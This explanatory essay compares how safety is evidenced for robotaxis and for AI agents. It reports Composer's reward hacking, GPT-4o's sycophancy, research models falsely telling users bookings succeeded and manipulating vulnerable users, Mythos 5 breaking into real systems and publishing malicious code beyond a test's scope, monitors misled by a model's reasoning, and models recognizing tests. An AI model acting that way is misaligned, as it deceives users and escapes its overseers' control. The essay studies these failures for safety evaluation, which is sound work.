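Waymo's main defense is its average record. When it announced the school bus recall, it cited twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The violations don't contradict that figure, because a crash rate doesn't count illegal passes in which the car hits no one.

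The company also points out that nobody was hurt in the school bus and Route 101 incidents. That matters, but it is limited evidence about the danger. After 24 passes without an injury, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in eight such passes would injure someone. The true risk is surely far lower, but we infer that from the cars' ability to still detect and brake for children, not from the 24 passes.

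Comparing the cars with human drivers is fairer to Waymo. Its Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and the five who did so in Austin on January 12 suggest that the human standard is low. If Waymo's cars illegally pass buses less often than people, replacing human drivers with them would make children safer on average. Requiring the cars to obey the law would still be reasonable, because one software change can correct thousands of them at once, and no police campaign could do that with human drivers.

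Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The evidence partly supports this. Waymo's own monitoring found the first bus incident the company traced to the August release. The company also restricted the service on the day of the flood and stopped freeway trips in May without waiting for a federal order. A company that never issued a recall might not be looking for problems.

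A recall shows only that a company has recognized a problem. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the first fix and kept entering closed freeway lanes after the June recall. A software fix is a new safety claim, so it needs its own tests before release and its own limit on incidents afterwards. Waymo validated the school bus fix before installing it, but hasn't published the tests or said how many further incidents would have led it to keep its cars away from schools.

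## What usage data has shown about AI agents

Some AI developers retrain a model on how people responded to the previous version and release the result within hours. If every software change is a new safety claim, these developers make several such claims a day.

These products are built on large language models, which generate text and computer code. A model working as an agent can also use tools such as a web browser. Developers train the models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, each one gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rewards can come from paid raters, automatic checks, or users' actions, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, accepting or rejecting a suggestion, or keeping or deleting the code an agent wrote.

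### A reward from the Tab key

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Too many wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's rule, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

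$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training favors showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and withholding one with a 10% chance.

The training method needs user responses to suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new data. Each round takes an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

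Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, which is enough to measure very rare failures if the data records them. Rejected suggestions are easy to see, but when a programmer accepts a suggestion that contains a security flaw, it appears in the data as a success.

### An agent retrained every five hours

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through a set of planned tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for anything but automated tests.

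The company checks the benefit with A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. In tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

During training, Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor gave failed tasks a negative reward but discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer began making incorrect calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

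The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it didn't write carried no penalty, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. This is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

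Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulated test, because people who need working code will object. They write that each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is good when applied to failures that programmers notice or the company already tracks, but weaker for harms that take longer to appear. Users currently respond to Composer's edits within an hour, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months.

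### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

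An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the reward, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.54. At 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.66 to 0.60. Changing the weighting is enough to make training favor flattery.

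OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A test for sycophancy that could affect the release decision | None existed |

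OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. The company trusted the good numbers over the experts' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

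OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model. A small planned test might have detected the sycophancy, for example by asking the model to assess 200 bad plans and counting how often it praised them. OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a hazard, since its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. Real use exposed the problem within three days, but by then all users had the update.

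### Training that finds the vulnerable users

Sycophancy in GPT-4o was widespread enough for people to notice. Training on ratings could also produce harmful behavior toward only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, over several rounds to earn better ratings.

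In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most of them rated good advice highly, but some were gullible or dependent and preferred to be encouraged to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from details in their background and encourage the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations from such a system would see about two with vulnerable users, and an average satisfaction score would not reveal the problem.

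In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behavior. Using a second AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

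The users in this study were language models, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often commercial systems learn to do this. Still, they suffice to show that a developer who trains on ratings needs to check what happens to small groups of users and to measure harm independently of the ratings.

### Searching conversations for harm

One such measure comes from the conversations themselves. Companies have too many for people to read, and having people read them would invade users' privacy, so companies use other AI models to read them first.

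*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for cases where the AI might distort someone's view of reality or take over their moral judgments or personal decisions. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest for severity. A privacy-preserving tool called Clio then grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so that researchers could study patterns without reading the chats.

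About one in 1,300 of the conversations studied (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. In some of these, the AI had repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them. At 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Over 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of human judgments. But the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. They also mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound.

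OpenAI has tried a more open-ended search, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). AI judges look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, then try to work out whether the model did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model, without checking what the user meant, wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and lost all their data.

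Searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens helps find unlisted hazards, because nobody has to name the failure first. The judges found some failures that users seemed unable to notice. But the search will tend to miss conversations that harm people while making them happy.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Developers who read users' conversations with a model can find harm only after release. To predict it beforehand, they can take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use.

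OpenAI had already been testing new models on real prompts, but it chose ones that had caused trouble before. Such prompts are useful for stress tests, but they distort estimates of how often bad behaviors occur. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses a random sample instead. For bad behaviors whose real rate changed by at least half after release, it correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the prompts chosen because they had caused trouble. Its predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

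For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous version, because many rates hardly changed. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, and these categories matter most for a release decision.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the replay system and the live product, rather than changes in what people asked. The company can probably fix many of these differences, but an underestimate this large could easily lead it to release a model it would otherwise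 have delayed.

Replay also makes a test harder for a model to distinguish from real use, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and if an unreleased model repeated them on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. So the researchers used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 work sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

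At first the imitation was poor. A separate model, acting as judge, had to pick the real session from a pair and chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell real from simulated. GPT-5.4's rates of bad behavior in simulation were also close to those in real sessions. These results are promising for agents, though they come from one company's employees and one kind of work.

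Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need realistic tests. WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute for private data. In the larger study, predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

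Replaying old conversations with the new model might have exposed the GPT-4o problem before release, since the model would have flattered people in those conversations too. But a person or an automated judge would still have had to recognize the flattery as a fault.

### Failures too rare to see in testing

OpenAI says its method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

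In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from much smaller tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ of a bad answer, which is useful even if no bad answer has appeared yet.

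They then convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of questions that score above $\psi$. For the most dangerous questions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that a plot of $\log S$ against $\psi$ will be close to a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ questions should be about as bad as the one question in $n$ with the highest score, so they set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

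$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the predicted worst case gets worse as $n$ grows. Suppose that the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line stays straight, it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in questions:

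| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably see no bad answers, but could still predict trouble at a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated questions for each. They made predictions from small samples and checked them against much larger samples. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

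A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100 risk. The researchers also predicted the total risk over many questions, which can be high even if no single question is very dangerous. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

The main assumption is that real users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which the test misses a rare kind. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. If the model's behavior on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behavior on the rare ones,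 no formula can predict the rare failures from the test results.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real prompts from WildChat that had been marked as toxic, scoring how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two simple test settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. However, the training data presumably has to include some of the rare inputs, which a developer may not have.

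Other researchers use importance sampling, as engineers do with simulated traffic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to make a model produce harmful answers more often by altering its internal activity, then correct for the change. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses rare-event methods to estimate how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. These methods can estimate how often a failure happens even when it is too rare to observe directly, but someone has to specify the failure first.

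### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the strongest case for relying on experience from real use. The company once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it withheld its GPT-2 model at first. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI argues that if each system resembles the last, the best way to make the next one safe is to study the current one in use, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that releasing systems in steps gives society time to adapt.

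After two years of selling developers access to its early models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A developer who relied only on predictions would have tested for some of the wrong kinds of misuse.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more recent example, an agent designed to work on its own for long periods. Employees who used it under monitoring saw it work around restrictions in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless one by one can add up to something nobody would approve. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they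 missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is a good example of gradual release because access was limited, people were watching the agent, and OpenAI could stop it. The GPT-4o update also had a small trial, but it mainly measured whether people liked the model, and the full release then took two days. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models may not apply to later ones, and that some future models may be too risky for general release.

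Critics of this approach can reply that people don't always complain when an AI system harms them. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, moral judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held even when the user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when people had acted on the AI's advice. Many of these users said they regretted it, and others may have had regrets but never returned to say so.

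The reply is strongest as an argument against training on ratings or using them as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against reading the conversations, since Sharma and colleagues found these cases without waiting for anyone to complain. But a conversation may contain no trace of the harm. For example, if an agent writes code that works but is insecure, the programmer may thank it without noticing the flaw.

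To measure harm like this, developers have to look outside the usage data. They could ask security experts to examine a random sample of the code that users accepted, or ask people weeks later how the advice they followed turned out. Such checks can be fairly small. If experts found no serious flaws in 3,000 randomly chosen edits, developers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted edits had a serious flaw that the experts would recognize. The same calculation applies to miles driven without a failure.

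## Whether the lessons from driving carry over to AI agents

Developers can use a record without failures to estimate an upper limit on an agent's failure rate per task, just as they can for a car's failure rate per mile, provided that the tasks or miles are comparable, failures show up in the record and the software stays the same. Cars only roughly meet these conditions, and agents usually do worse, with some important exceptions.

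### Counting tasks instead of miles

Suppose an agent completes 3 billion tasks without causing harm. By the 3/n rule, its developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one task in a billion is harmful. If people give the agent a billion tasks a day, the developer can collect this evidence in three days. But at that scale, a rate of one in a billion allows about one harmful task every day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is. It would be a very good record if the agent ruined a spreadsheet each day, but a disaster if it broke into a hospital each day.

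Agents complete plenty of tasks, but a task is a worse unit for measuring safety than a mile. Some miles are more dangerous than others, but human drivers use the same streets, so self-driving cars can be compared with them fairly. A task can be anything from a one-line question to a job that takes all night. A clean record on mostly short questions is weak evidence about long jobs, so developers would have to count tasks separately by length, type and the tools the agent can use.

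The bound also stops applying when the agent changes. A developer who replaces the model, adds a tool or rewrites the standing instructions has a different system with no record yet. Cursor, for example, retrains Composer every five hours. If an agent retrained that often handled a billion tasks a day, each version would complete about 208 million. Even if none of those tasks caused harm, the upper bound would still be about 14 harmful tasks a day.

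Even one model's behavior can change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behavior in ChatGPT often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The websites and programs an agent relies on also change without the developer's involvement.

Agents change faster than cars, but their developers can also gather evidence faster. A developer that changed nothing for three days could collect its 3 billion tasks, while a robotaxi fleet could need more than a year on unchanged software to show that it matches the human death rate.

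### Benchmarks and boundaries

"Safer than a person" is a much harder standard to apply to AI agents than to self-driving cars. Police reports and mileage surveys give a crash rate for human drivers, but nobody keeps similar records for office work, such as how many databases people damage per million tasks. A developer could give programmers and an agent the same jobs and ask experts to check the results without knowing who did which. That would work for common mistakes, but if programmers do something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 9.6 million human tasks.

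An operating domain is also harder to define for an agent. A robotaxi company can draw its service area on a map, but people ask a general-purpose agent for whatever they like. Developers can still restrict what an agent can do, for example by letting it read one company's code but not send messages or spend money. Software can enforce such permissions more exactly than a car can judge whether fog is too thick. If the restrictions work, an agent with narrow permissions may therefore have a better-defined operating domain than a car, while an agent with free use of the web has a much less defined one.

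### A simulation connected to the real internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which restrictions failed while it was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. They broke into real organizations' systems while trying to complete the exercises.

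In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository removed it less than an hour later. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first largely accepted such statements, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

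Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards for these tests, and it thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are still useful for the comparison with cars because they show how hard an agent's failures can be to notice. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other cases as serious.

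An agent's failures are harder to notice than a car's, since a serious car crash rarely goes unnoticed for seven months. But they can be easier to reconstruct. The transcripts recorded each action and the reasons the model gave for it, which is more than investigators have for most car crashes.

Automated monitors can miss failures too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. When monitors miss failures, a clean record rules out less harm. If a monitor detects only one harmful task in ten, 3 billion tasks with no detected harm are still consistent with about ten harmful tasks a day.

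### One model, many copies

An agent's failures are also unlikely to be independent. In another of the four incidents, the agent attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026 during a test that deliberately allowed open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. Most runs did not fail this way, but a failure in one was a strong sign that others would follow.

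Suppose the 3 billion clean tasks were 3 million different tasks, each repeated 1,000 times with the same result. The developer would then have only 3 million independent tests, and the bound would rise to one in a million, which allows an average of 1,000 harmful tasks a day. Robotaxis also share software, as Waymo's repeated trips into the same roadworks showed, but a popular model can have far more copies running than any robotaxi fleet has cars.

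### Attackers and very large losses

Some users of AI search for ways to make it fail, whereas pedestrians rarely search for ways to go undetected by a robotaxi. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven areas of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

AI agents are far more exposed to deliberate attacks than self-driving cars are, and a failure rate measured on ordinary users is a poor guide to that risk. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards by chance, an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times a day and share it with others. Developers have to estimate this risk by hiring people to attack the model.

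The damage from one failure also varies more with AI agents than with cars. A car crash can kill several people, but it happens in one place. Most agent failures do less harm than a car crash, while the worst could spread through many computer systems before anyone reacts.

The average loss per task is hard to measure when rare failures cause most of the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that one task in 10 million causes $1,000 of damage and one in 10 billion causes $10 billion. The rarer failure accounts for 99.99% of the expected loss, but a record of 3 billion tasks has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. Limits on an agent's spending and access can cap the loss from a single mistake, so they may do more for safety than a longer record without failures.

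### Tests that a model can recognize

If a clean record is weak evidence of safety, validation has to rely more on planned tests. But a model may be able to detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts of both and asked which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, chosen at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three closed-source model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, the study didn't measure whether they think about being tested while working, or act on it.

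A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. In one set of open-weight models, adding or removing written remarks about being tested changed the answers little or not at all. So recognizing a test doesn't always make its result worthless, but a developer can't assume that the effect is small.

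A model's remarks about being tested have already stopped one assessment. According to an Anthropic document quoted by Ivanov, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misbehavior in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Apollo declined to issue an assessment.

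Anthropic ran into the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, and this time the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in real use. These percentages are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often they fail in real use.

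Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI's researchers think evaluators shouldn't excuse a model's bad behavior on the grounds that the model described its surroundings as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault. This is sensible, since the model had already mistaken a real network for a simulated one.

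Models can recognize when they are being tested, which strengthens the case for using deployment data to build tests. A model mistook OpenAI's replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI uses records of its staff working with a coding agent to check how realistic its test scenarios are.

But realistic data won't contain difficult situations that ordinary users seldom encounter. Anthropic says it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A random sample of ordinary conversations probably wouldn't have included one either. Engineers had to design that test, and Anthropic has since added it to its pre-release checks.

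### Cheaper to replay, contain and undo

Developers have one large advantage over carmakers because they can copy an agent and much of its surroundings. Anthropic's investigators restarted the models from chosen points in the incident transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. When they added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Crash investigators can also vary a simulated crash, but they have to model the road and the other driver. Developers can give an agent an exact copy of a code repository, but people and live websites are as hard to imitate as traffic.

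Developers can also increase an agent's freedom in steps. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, describes a sequence that starts with tests on recorded incidents, followed by tests in sandboxes, which are closed copies of a system. The agent then runs in shadow mode, which Tesla also uses, before a limited release with a few reversible actions. At each step, the developer should claim no more than the tests so far have covered.

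For the limited release, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and restoring the old one immediately if results get worse. Common faults should show up quickly, but rare ones could be missed. At a billion tasks a day, a 5% release would handle 50 million tasks on its first day. Even if none of those were harmful, the full release could still produce up to about 60 harmful tasks a day.

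The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that staged release and live monitoring should become the center of safety work, and that pre-release tests should support them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before staff used it more widely, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

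This argument is strong for tasks that people can undo. If an agent damages a database that has a backup, engineers can restore both the data and the previous model. But they can't recall a leaked password or an email that someone has already read. A monitor has to block such actions beforehand, and monitors vary in how well they do this. Anthropic estimates that a safeguard in its coding product, which checks actions before they run, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model involved in another incident. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors built to stop models from escaping a sandbox reliably caught the behavior.

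### Safety cases for AI models

A developer has to combine these tests, monitors and usage records into a reason for releasing a model. Clymer and colleagues were among the first to adapt the safety case for this purpose, in 2024. The same year, Buhl and colleagues divided it into four parts in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). For a coding agent inside a company, these might be:

| Part | Example |
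|---|---|
| Objective | The agent must not give outsiders access to the company's systems. |
| Scope | It works on one code repository, without internet access. |
| Argument | It can't reach outside systems, and a monitor blocks attempts to change its permissions. |
| Evidence | Engineers attacked the sandbox for a month, and the monitor caught 990 of 1,000 staged attempts. |

The easiest argument for a model's safety is that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, which developers can support by testing its abilities. This argument stops working as models improve. Developers can then argue that safeguards would contain a capable model, or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause harm. Safeguards depend on monitors like the one that Mythos 5's reasoning misled, and the claim about the model's behavior depends on tests that it may recognize as tests.

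AISI announced a program of safety case "sketches" in August 2024. It warned readers not to expect high confidence from these early sketches, because the field lacked established theory and practice. In November it published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

Anthropic has since published risk reports that resemble safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, includes deployment data (usage patterns and experience with earlier models) as well as monitoring of training and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets.

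Safety engineers find much of this work inadequate. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that published AI safety cases mostly argue that a system is safe because its developer found no problem before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. They want AI safety cases to cover a model's whole life, from training decisions to retirement.

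The history of Mythos 5 supports the argument that safety cases should cover training. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, and left out some exercises meant to teach appropriate limits when training the second. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The small difference in test results was easy to dismiss, but a safety case that covered training would have required Anthropic to justify the omission.

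A more basic criticism is that the evidence is weak, and arranging it differently cannot fix that. Anthropic says that designing tests representative of a model's behavior in real use is an open research problem, and its pre-release audits found no sign of misbehavior as severe as that in the incidents. For an agent with narrow permissions and reversible actions, a developer can rely mostly on the restrictions, which engineers can test directly. For a capable agent with open internet access, the case depends much more on predicting the model's behavior, and the evidence for such predictions is still weak.

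Outside reviewers have had varying access to the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. One review of the August 2026 report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's document, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
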